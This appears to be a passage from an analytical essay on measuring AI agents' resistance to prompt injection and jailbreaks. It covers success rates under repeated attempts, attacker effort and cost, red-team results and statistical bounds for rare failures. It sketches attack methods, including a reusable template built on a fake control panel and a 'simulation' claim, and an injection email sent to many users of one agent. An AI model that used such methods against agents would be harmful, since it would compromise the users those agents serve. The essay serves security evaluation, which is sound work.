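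The Opus 4.5 results leave the same question open. Suppose 63% of the scenarios each had a 7.5% chance of being breached per attempt and the other 37% could never be breached. The success rates would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0% at one, ten and 100 attempts, very close to all three published figures. At 1,000 attempts, the rate would still be 63%, whereas a power law through the last two published figures gives about 79%. The chart doesn't show which estimate is closer. A tester could find out by making several hundred more attempts in the scenarios that were not breached in the first 100, if there were enough new attacks to try.

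### The two email agents under repeated attempts

Agent A fails 1% of the time in each of 100 scenarios. Agent B fails 30% of the time in two of them and never in the other 98. Repeated attempts widen the gap between the two agents' chances of a breach, but which agent looks safer depends on how the attacker chooses scenarios. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| How the attacker chooses | A, 10 attempts | B, 10 attempts | A, 100 attempts | B, 100 attempts |
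|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one scenario at random and stays there | 9.6% | 1.9% | 63% | 2% |
| Picks a new scenario at random each time | 9.6% | 5.8% | 63% | 45% |
| Always picks the weakest scenario | 9.6% | 97% | 63% | almost 100% |

The first row is ASR@k, which a benchmark would report. With 100 attempts per scenario, a tester would expect to break about 63 of A's scenarios and two of B's. By this measure B is far safer, and its lead is much larger than the gap between the single-attempt averages of 1% for A and 0.6% for B. Yet within ten attempts, an attacker who knows B's weak scenarios will almost certainly succeed against B but would probably fail against A.

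In the middle row, the formula gives the right answer with B's average of 0.6%, because each attempt is a new draw from all 100 scenarios. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish an attacker who keeps working on one harmful request from one who switches between requests at random. Neither assumption is safer for every agent, so a tester needs to know which one describes the attacker.

An attacker who starts with no knowledge of B can also find its weak scenarios by trial and error. Picking scenarios at random, this attacker needs about 167 attempts on average for a first success against B, compared with 100 against A. But the first success reveals one of B's weak scenarios, and if the attacker can recreate it, each further success takes only about three attempts. B is therefore much easier to breach repeatedly, with ten successes taking about 197 attempts, compared with 1,000 against A.

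### When attempts are not independent

Repeating an attempt may not give the attacker a new chance of success. B's 30% failure rate in a weak scenario could mean that every email works 30% of the time, or that 30% of wordings always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who keeps sending the same wording has only a 30% chance of ever succeeding, so the formula's 97% figure for ten attempts is far too high. An attacker who writes a new, unrelated wording each time still has a 97% chance. A tester can tell these cases apart by sending each wording several times and recording its results separately.

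### Attackers who learn or run out of ideas

The formula also assumes that the chance of success is the same on every attempt. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than it predicts. Suppose the chance starts at 1% and doubles after every ten attempts. The attacker then has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts, compared with 33% if the chance stays at 1%. Extrapolating from the first ten attempts would miss most of this rise. A test with a weak attacker would also miss most of it, as Gray Swan's stronger attacker showed in the Fable 5.1 tests.

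Other attackers run out of attacks to try. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreak methods given the same number of calls to the target model, points out that a method with only $K$ prepared candidates cannot improve after call $K$. Its curve then goes flat, so a prediction that extends the earlier rise will be too high. With a list as long as the one used in the Opus 4.5 test, this could happen soon after 100 attempts. A real attacker who reached the end of the list could write more attacks or get them from someone else, so the flat part may reflect the length of the list more than the actual danger.

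### Detection and lockout

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody stops the attacker, so long curves are too pessimistic for a system that blocks suspicious senders. If each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of getting the attacker locked out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

With $d$ at 5%, an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding against A falls from almost certain to 17%. In one of B's weak scenarios, the chance is still 90%, because the attacker usually succeeds before being locked out. Detection therefore protects an agent with many small weaknesses much better than one with a large weakness that the attacker already knows about.

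An attacker with several accounts gets another chance with each one. If a lockout affects only one account and the company cannot link the accounts, the same calculation shows that an attacker with ten of them will succeed against A about 84% of the time. The 17% figure applies only if the company can recognise the attacker when they come back.

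## Measuring security by the attacker's effort

Lockouts protect an agent because each attempt uses up some of an attacker's limited time and money. A tester can therefore report how much time and money a breach takes instead of how often attacks succeed. A criminal who stands to gain $500 will attack an agent that costs $50 to breach but not one that costs $50,000, regardless of how often each agent failed in testing.

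### From safes to passwords

Safes are already rated by the effort it takes to break into them. The testing company UL's standard for burglary-resistant safes (2009) classifies them by the tools attackers may use, how many minutes they get and which sides they may attack. A TL-30 safe resists tools on its door and front face for 30 minutes, and a TRTL-60X6 safe resists tools and torches on its door and body for 60 minutes. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, only the time when a tool is touching the safe counts, so a real burglary would take longer.

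Computer scientists borrowed the idea and called it the "work factor". In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated it with a four-letter password, which is adequate against someone typing guesses by hand but almost useless against a computer. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. A person who types a guess every ten seconds would need up to 53 days to try them all, but a computer that tests a million per second would need less than half a second.

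Saltzer and Schroeder warned that measuring security by the attacker's effort works only imperfectly for computers. Many protections can't be defeated by guessing, so an attacker looks for a programming error instead, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search takes. Looking for a wording that fools an AI agent is more like searching for an error than like guessing a password.

When Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by effort, they dealt with this uncertainty by treating the effort as random. If $E$ is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, then

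$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

is the chance that the system survives an attack of effort $e$. They wanted effort to cover money, time, experience and ability, including any time spent studying a separate copy of the system. A bribe would count too, although it takes almost no time.

They left open how quickly $R(e)$ falls. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which makes each further hour less productive, but they also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. Some systems might survive unlimited effort, and then the average effort to a breach would be infinite. They also noted that after the first breach, an attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness again with very little effort.

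### What a bounty reveals

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) expresses the attacker's effort as a price. A system's cost to break is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company can estimate this cost by offering rewards for vulnerabilities.

Suppose the company pays an outsider $5,000 for a working attack on a competitor's product. The cost to break that product is then at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. To show that its own product is harder to break, the company offers $10,000 for every new vulnerability, repairs each one and waits until the reports stop. Schechter argues that anyone who could find another vulnerability for less than $10,000 would have claimed the reward. The security company RSA used a similar offer of up to $200,000 to reassure customers about its encryption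 keys.

The upper limit is reliable because somebody has sold an attack at that price. The lower limit is reliable only if at least one person could find the flaw for less than the reward, has heard of the offer and would rather have the reward than use the attack. Another difficulty with AI agents is that the reports may never stop, because a developer can train an agent to resist a reported prompt injection and still leave it vulnerable to the next wording.

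### The parts of a red-team budget

The best data so far on attackers' effort against AI agents come from red teams, whose budgets include attempts, queries, hours and money. An attempt is one try at getting the agent to take the unsafe action. Queries are all calls to the target, including those the attacker makes only to see how it reacts. Hours and money cover both preparing the attack and carrying it out.

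Access is what the attacker can see and change, such as the agent's reasoning or one email in its inbox. Skill matters because an expert may need ten tries where a beginner needs a thousand. If an AI model writes the attacks, the choice of model largely takes the place of skill.

### Sixteen attacking agents

Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from November 2026, shows how much these parts matter. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a user. In one, the agent books a tutoring session, and an injection in the booking tool's reply is meant to make it enter blood-pressure readings in a health tracker.

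The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test up to 20 injections on the target, so the group has at most 320 queries per scenario. The agents see how the target responds, post notes for one another and look up the best attempts so far. They also start with a list of strategies that the researchers collected in earlier runs against an older Gemini model. The search ends as soon as one injection works.

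The table gives the share of scenarios in which each defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
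| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon also resisted in all 100 scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash attacked it with 150 queries. In a separate set of runs, its resistance was 99.1% against 3.8 Flash and about 97% against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A tester with only the three Flash models would have concluded that 150 queries gain an attacker almost nothing. But when Argon attacked itself with the same number of queries, it succeeded in 13 scenarios.

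The last two columns give two points on the curve that Littlewood's group wanted. For Argon, $R(150)$ is 87% and $R(320)$ is 66%. The first 150 queries broke 13 scenarios and the next 170 broke 21, although fewer were left to break. We would expect this if the attackers were learning from their failures, but with only 34 broken scenarios, some of the difference could be chance. We can't calculate the average effort to a breach, because 66 scenarios never broke. We can still bound the median, which is above 320 queries for Argon and below 150 for each of the other six models.

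The attackers' prior knowledge had a large effect on their success. The researchers had Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash without the prepared list of strategies. When the attackers could carry nothing over between scenarios, 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When they could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, that figure fell to 5%. The limit of 150 queries per scenario therefore understates the effort behind a success in a later scenario, which may depend on thousands of queries made in earlier ones.

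Access mattered too. When the Gemini 3.8 Flash attackers could read Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance at 150 queries fell from 100% to 92%.

These percentages do not describe the products that customers use, because the researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. They also chose harmless goals for the attacker, such as the blood-pressure entry, to measure whether a model ignores instructions from third parties separately from whether it recognises danger. They point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Still, a model that enters a blood-pressure reading on a stranger's orders might refuse to send the stranger money, so Argon's 34% of broken scenarios could be too high for openly harmful goals.

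The group ran one test with outside defences turned on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark and succeeded in six of them within 25 queries. The scenarios, attacker and budget all differed from those in the main test, so the result doesn't show how much the defences helped.

### What 464 people spent

Human effort is harder to measure. In the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made roughly 272,000 attempts over three weeks, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The table shows five of the competition's 13 models.

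| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | about 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | about 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 12 |

The last column is just the reciprocal of the success rate, so a tester who measures effort as attempts per success learns nothing that the average didn't already show. A useful measure of effort has to include the resources each attempt takes, and to separate the resources needed to find an attack from those needed to reuse it.

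The prize fund comes to 15 cents per attempt, or about $29 per success against Opus 4.5. If each participant worked for ten hours and their time is worth $50 an hour, the cost is 85 cents per attempt, or about $170 per success. Either way, a success against Opus 4.5 costs ten times as much as one against a model that breaks once every 20 attempts, but the dollar figure depends almost entirely on how one values the participants' time.

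The average effort per success also hides how unevenly skill is distributed. One participant wrote a template with a fake control panel and a claim that the agent is inside a simulation. Inventing it may have taken days, but with only minor edits it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate, perhaps partly because people reused attacks like this one, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports no sign of a plateau.

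### When a thief can reuse an attack

Schechter suggests that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100. In a footnote he adds that this holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A criminal using prompt injection can easily spread the cost by sending the same email to everyone who uses the same agent.

Suppose a thief spends $10,000 to find an email that works on a popular agent. Each copy costs one cent to send, succeeds 1% of the time and earns $200 when it does, so the thief gains an average of $1.99 per copy. If $D$ is the cost of finding the attack, $q$ the success rate, $\ell$ the loot and $m$ the cost of sending one copy, the thief breaks even after

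$$n = \frac{D}{q\ell - m} = \frac{10{,}000}{1.99} \approx 5{,}025$$

copies. Sending 10,000 copies brings an expected profit of $9,900. A customer who compared the $10,000 cost of an attack with their own possible loss of $200 would feel safe by a factor of 50, and they would be wrong.

The 1% success rate is invented. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. At a 50% success rate, the thief would break even after about 100 copies. But the reruns used the same scenario each time, and a thief who can't see what each victim's agent is doing should expect a lower rate.

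The defender can make reuse less profitable by spotting the attack. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider a thief who robs one victim after another until somebody discovers the method and blocks it. They value the method at

$$\frac{\text{chance of success} \times \text{loot} - \text{chance of conviction} \times \text{fine}}{\text{chance that one use exposes the method}}.$$

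Doubling the chance of exposure halves the attack's value, even if nobody ever catches the thief. In the email example, with no risk of conviction, the attack is worth less than $10,000 if more than about one copy in 5,000 leads the provider to block it.

That protection fails if all the copies arrive before anyone can react, which Schechter and Smith call parallel theft. The thief cannot tailor the attack to each victim, and the burst of activity is easier to notice. To deter such thieves, Schechter and Smith recommend varied defences, so that each additional target adds to the risk of discovery. When thousands of companies use the same agent with the same filters, their defences lack this variety.

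Reuse also changes the ranking of the two invented email agents. Suppose each attempt costs $10, a breach earns $100, and the attacker starts with no knowledge of either agent. Agent A fails 1% of the time everywhere, so each breach costs about $1,000. Agent B's first breach costs about $1,670, because the attacker must first find one of its two weak scenarios by chance. B therefore has the higher cost to break and looks safer. But if the attacker can recreate that scenario, each further breach costs only about $33. Attacking A always loses money, but attacking B becomes profitable from the 25th breach. An attacker who already knows B's weak scenarios pays only about $33 even for the first breach.

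### How reliable are effort estimates?

The most obvious objection is that an estimate depends on the testers. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that a one-step persuasion attack produced harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 in 0.42% of attempts and from Fable 5.1 in 7.63%. But Franco used a different attacking model in each round, so each figure depends on both the attacker and the target. Franco doubts that the change of attacker explains the whole difference, because Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 in one category of harm under another type of attack, and a stronger attacker should have made that result less likely. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference came from the attacker.

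Studies also differ on how much extra effort helps the attacker. In Franco's tests, most successes came within one or two rounds of refinement, and further rounds added little. DeepMind's attackers did better against Argon in the second part of their budget than in the first. The two studies used different attacks and targets, but the contrast is a reason not to take a flat success curve as proof of a strong defence, because the attacker may have run out of ideas.

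Attacks also take less effort as attacking models improve. With 150 queries, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Argon as the attacker lowered the average resistance of DeepMind's seven defending models from 38.7% to 23.1%. Argon may cost more per query, so the drop in the dollar cost of an attack could be smaller. But once a model is on sale, anyone can pay to use it, and security estimates made with its predecessor are out of date.

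The effort an attack takes can fall even faster when attackers share what works. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. If attacks on the strongest model leak, attackers can skip most of the work of breaking the weaker ones. Defenders gain from sharing too, because by Schechter and Smith's formula each victim who reports an attack makes it less valuable.

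Finally, a red team's failure after spending its whole budget shows little about how a better attacker would do, as Argon's perfect record against the three Flash models illustrates.

These are good reasons to distrust a single, permanent estimate of the attacker's effort, but they apply equally to attack success rates, which also depend on who attacks, with what model and after how much practice. An effort estimate at least requires the tester to state the attacker's resources, so a customer can judge whether real criminals are likely to have more.

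### Making budgets comparable

To compare two agents by effort, the tester should give the same attacker the same budget against both. The statement of that budget should include:

- attempts and queries, per scenario and in total, and the rule for stopping;
- hours of human work and money, including the cost of preparation;
- the attackers' experience, or the exact attacking model and its settings;
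- what the attackers could see and change, and what they knew at the start;
- whether they could carry lessons from one scenario to the next;
- which defences were on, what counted as a success, and the date.

The results should cover several budget levels, because the ranking at one budget can reverse at another. They should also separate the effort needed for the first breach from the effort needed to repeat it, since B looks better than A on one of these measures and far worse on the other.

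DeepMind's main result for Gemini 4 Argon nearly meets this standard. With outside defences off, sixteen cooperating agents running the same model broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries each and 34 within 320. The agents had prepared strategies but could not see the target's reasoning. A company would still need to know how much those queries cost in dollars and how often each successful injection works when reused.

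## Failures too rare to appear in tests

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote in 100 scenarios. Its failure rate against this attacker could still be above zero, because an agent that fails in one scenario in 200 will get through 100 scenarios without a failure about 61% of the time. A tester can use a perfect score to work out how high the failure rate could be before the test would probably have revealed it.

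### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This bound is exact. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so

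$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 such runs (2.95% by the exact formula) and about 0.3% after 1,000. The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent's rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what the tester believed before the test. A tester who began by considering every failure rate equally likely should, after $n$ runs without a failure, put the chance of another $n$ without one at $(n+1)/(2n+1)$. That is about one half, and a popular agent may do $n$ tasks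 in its first hour on sale.

The exact method also works when a test has a few failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to certify control software that a buyer can run but not inspect. After $k$ failures, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is 5%. For large $n$, this is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two. The more familiar "plus or minus" formula, based on the bell curve, is unreliable with so few failures. With no failures, it gives a margin of error of zero, however short the test.

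The bound also assumes the tester ran the test only once. Agent A, which fails 1% of the time everywhere, has a 37% chance of completing a 100-run test without a failure. A developer who ran the test three times and published only the best result would have a 75% chance of reporting a perfect score.

### Fable 5.1's browser test

In Anthropic's browser test, attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. No attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded with auto mode on. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

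If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.27%. But the ten attempts in each scenario share the same web pages, task and attacker goal, so they may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the test contains only 110 independent trials and the bound is 2.7%.

The results without safeguards suggest that successes cluster in particular scenarios. All 29 successes came from ten scenarios. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, we would expect them to be spread over about 26.

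This gives a figure in between. In the ten weak scenarios, attacks succeeded 29% of the time. Suppose that, with auto mode on, a small share of scenarios is just as weak and the rest never fail. Ten attempts on a weak scenario would produce at least one success 97% of the time, so at most about 2.8% of scenarios could be weak. The bound on the success rate per attempt would then be 29% of 2.8%, or about 0.8%. If auto mode makes the remaining weak scenarios harder to break, this bound moves closer to 0.27%.

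A customer who does not want to rely on such assumptions can use the 2.7% as a bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would work within ten attempts. This bound still assumes that the scenarios are independent. Anthropic curated them, and people who write many attacks tend to reuse ideas. If the 110 scenarios contained only 30 different ideas, and each idea worked either in every scenario that used it or in none, the bound would be 9.5%.

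The test also provides little evidence about which model is safest with auto mode on. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 either, and one succeeded against Fable 5. A difference of one success in 1,100 attempts could easily be chance. Without safeguards, the rates for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 were far enough apart to distinguish them.

None of these bounds covers an attacker who adapts. Anthropic's attacks came from testing against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody rewrote them to get past auto mode. Argon had a perfect score against Gemini 3.8 Flash's attacks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% for its failure rate against that attacker. But Argon's own attacks succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios.

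### A perfect score for either email agent

Suppose the company choosing between agents A and B runs each once in each of the 100 scenarios. The chance of seeing no failures is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, for A, and $0.7^2$, or 49%, for B. B would get a perfect score about half the time, even though attacks on it succeed 30% of the time in two of the scenarios.

After a perfect score, the 3% bound is right for both agents' averages, which are 1% and 0.6%. It remains valid even though B's scenarios differ, because unequal rates make a perfect score less likely than equal rates with the same average. (If B failed 0.6% of the time everywhere, it would get a perfect score 55% of the time.)

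The bound for any single scenario is much weaker. One run without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. To lower the bound to 1% for one scenario, the company would need 299 runs without a failure. Doing this for all 100 scenarios would take about 30,000 runs.

A weakness as large as B's is easier to find. With ten runs per scenario, the chance that B never fails is less than one in 1,000. Testers can therefore find large weaknesses by repeating each scenario only a few times, provided that their list includes the scenarios where the agent is weak.

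### A million years of testing

The rule of three also gives the number of test runs needed to support a claim. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. Measuring a rare failure rate accurately takes even more runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs.

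Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. For some equipment, they require a failure probability of about one in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing such a system would take. If it fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

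Butler and Finelli then considered two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the curve. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. According to the fitted curve, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

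The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test of feasible length also can't confirm independence when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

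The same caution applies to auto mode's two layers. If each layer missed 1% of attacks and they failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 would succeed. Confirming this would take about 30,000 attacks without a success, far more than the 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. They also considered evidence other than tests, such as a developer's record with similar products. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but in some applications that claim would still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. They thought the honest response was either not to use such a system or to accept openly that its safety is less certain than required.

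Other authors later cited the paper as if it had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they set no such limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. Faster computers had already moved the limit, because engineers could simulate far more use than in 1993. As the number of runs grows, however, errors in the test matter more relative to chance, including errors in the program that decides whether a run has failed.

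Few AI agents need aircraft-level reliability, and a large developer can test an agent on a million simulated emails in parallel. But if an AI judge checks the results, its false alarms could far outnumber the real failures. And if the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, three million runs with no detected failures will give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, even if the agent fails much more often.

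### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Researchers have tried to learn more from each run than whether it passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider how likely a request is to produce a harmful answer, since a request that a model refuses today may still produce one 1 time in 10,000. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the chance of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. Testers can then measure how close a request comes to succeeding, even if it has never succeeded.

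The next step is to look at the highest of these probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ requests. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c},$$

where the tester estimates $C$ and $c$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the logarithm by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a chance of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed about one time in 460 and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no harmful answer at all.

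The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

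Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence. A smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term. The forecasts were right three quarters of the time about when the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The method works only if weaknesses vary smoothly across scenarios, so that results from the fairly weak ones can be used to predict the very weak ones. Agent B has no fairly weak scenarios. If the company tested B in a random 30 of the 100 scenarios, it would have a 49% chance of missing both weak ones. Every measured probability would then be zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

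Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. This is reasonable for ordinary users, and for an attacker who keeps using one fixed program to generate attacks. The team used its forecasts to predict which of two such programs would find the stronger request for the same cost. It was right 63% of the time, or 79% when the true difference was more than a hundredfold.

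An adaptive attacker violates the assumption because it changes what it tries after each failed attempt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work. Adaptation can make a large difference. Opus 4.8, Fable 5.1's fallback model, resisted almost all of the static attacks but few of the trained attacker's, though the scenarios also differed. A curve fitted to the static attacks forecasts the results of more attacks of that kind, so it doesn't cover the trained attacker's.

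### Sampling where failures cluster

If a few kinds of input cause most failures, a tester can use fewer runs by concentrating on those inputs. Kim and colleagues looked for such inputs in school maths problems by varying the names and numbers in nine templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about fruit, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35.

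The method starts by sampling all versions equally. After each round, it gives more weight to the names and numbers that appeared in the failures, and after ten rounds most of the samples are inputs that tend to cause failures. The tester also keeps drawing some problems from the original mix, in case the method has missed a kind of failure.

The failure rate in this biased sample is much too high. The last step corrects it by weighting each failure by how often its input occurs in the original mix, divided by how often the tester sampled it. Suppose one value in 100 makes a model fail 10% of the time and the others never do. The true rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would produce about one failure. A tester who uses the bad value in half the runs will see about 50. Each counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a failure, which gives one failure per 1,000 runs, or 0.1%. Both methods give the same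 estimate on average, but the weighted estimate varies much less from test to test.

In the best case, with one model on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. Most other reductions were far smaller, often between twofold and tenfold. The reductions were largest when the model answered each problem many times and the majority answer counted, because voting removes random slips and leaves systematic errors. On one template, three models with more than 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%, differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

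The method would reduce the number of runs far more for email agent B than for agent A. A tester who knew B's two weak scenarios and sampled only those could estimate its 0.6% average with about 70 times fewer runs. Agent A's failures are spread evenly, so sampling only some scenarios would not help. Testers must also observe some failures before the method can identify where they cluster. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate. Where a million runs produced no failures, they could report only an exact upper bound on the failure rate of about five in a million, at a confidence level above 95%.

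The biased sample is more relevant to an attack than the corrected estimate, which weights scenarios by the tester's original mix, where B's weak scenarios make up 2%. An attacker who has found those scenarios can use only them and will succeed 30% of the time. For security, the tester should therefore publish the failure rate on the worst inputs next to the corrected average. However, the search covers only the inputs the tester thought to vary, and an attacker may change something else.

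### Amplifying a failure

Safety training can make a failure so rare that nobody can tell how well the training worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write programs that always take the same time to compare two secret codes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time this takes can leak information about the secret. Typically, neither the original model nor the trained one fails in 2,000 runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.15% for both, so the test can't show whether the training helped.

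Their method, ALE, makes the failure common, measures it there, and calculates back to the rare rate. Training changes the probability of every possible next piece of text, or token. For each token, let $d$ be the logarithm of its probability in the original model minus the logarithm in the trained one. ALE creates a family of artificial models:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,d - \log Z_\alpha,$$

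where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Positive values push the model further in the opposite direction from the training, so the failure that the training suppressed becomes more common.

The tester then has to choose a value of $\alpha$. Calculating back to the original model's failure rate works only while the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in $\alpha$, which stops being true once the model fails most of the time. ALE picks a value just before that point by measuring how far the artificial models' outputs have drifted from the original's, which doesn't require anyone to judge the outputs.

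In the example, the chosen value of $\alpha$ was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed. The token probabilities in those 124 runs show how quickly each failing answer becomes less likely as $\alpha$ falls, and the average of these rates gives the slope of the line. Suppose each step of 1 divided the failure rate by five. The trained model, 5.5 steps away, would then fail about once in 58,000 runs. An error in the slope compounds over this distance. If each step divided the rate by four instead, the estimate would be about once in 17,000.

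Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The rates went down to a few in 100,000, where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands of runs. The largest errors were for longer pieces of code, with one estimate too low by a factor of eight and another too high by a factor of five. A second calculation on the same runs, which reweights failures much as Kim and colleagues do, was sometimes far less accurate. For one task it gave about 1/77 of the true rate, because the amplified model had not written any of the failing programs that the trained model writes.

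ALE requires the token probabilities of the model before and after training, which a developer has but a customer of a closed model usually does not. It can amplify only failures that the training affected. The evidence so far covers one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so it is too early to rely on ALE for an agent that takes dozens of steps with outside tools.

ALE estimates how often one prompt will cause a failure if an attacker keeps repeating it. This is useful but narrow, because the attacker can also change the prompt, and an estimate for the old wording does not carry over to the new one.

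### Behaviour too rare to investigate

Before publishing its safety report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Mythos 5, review the section on whether Fable 5.1 might act against its developers' or users' intentions. According to the review, the tests had few scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well. It regards this as an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

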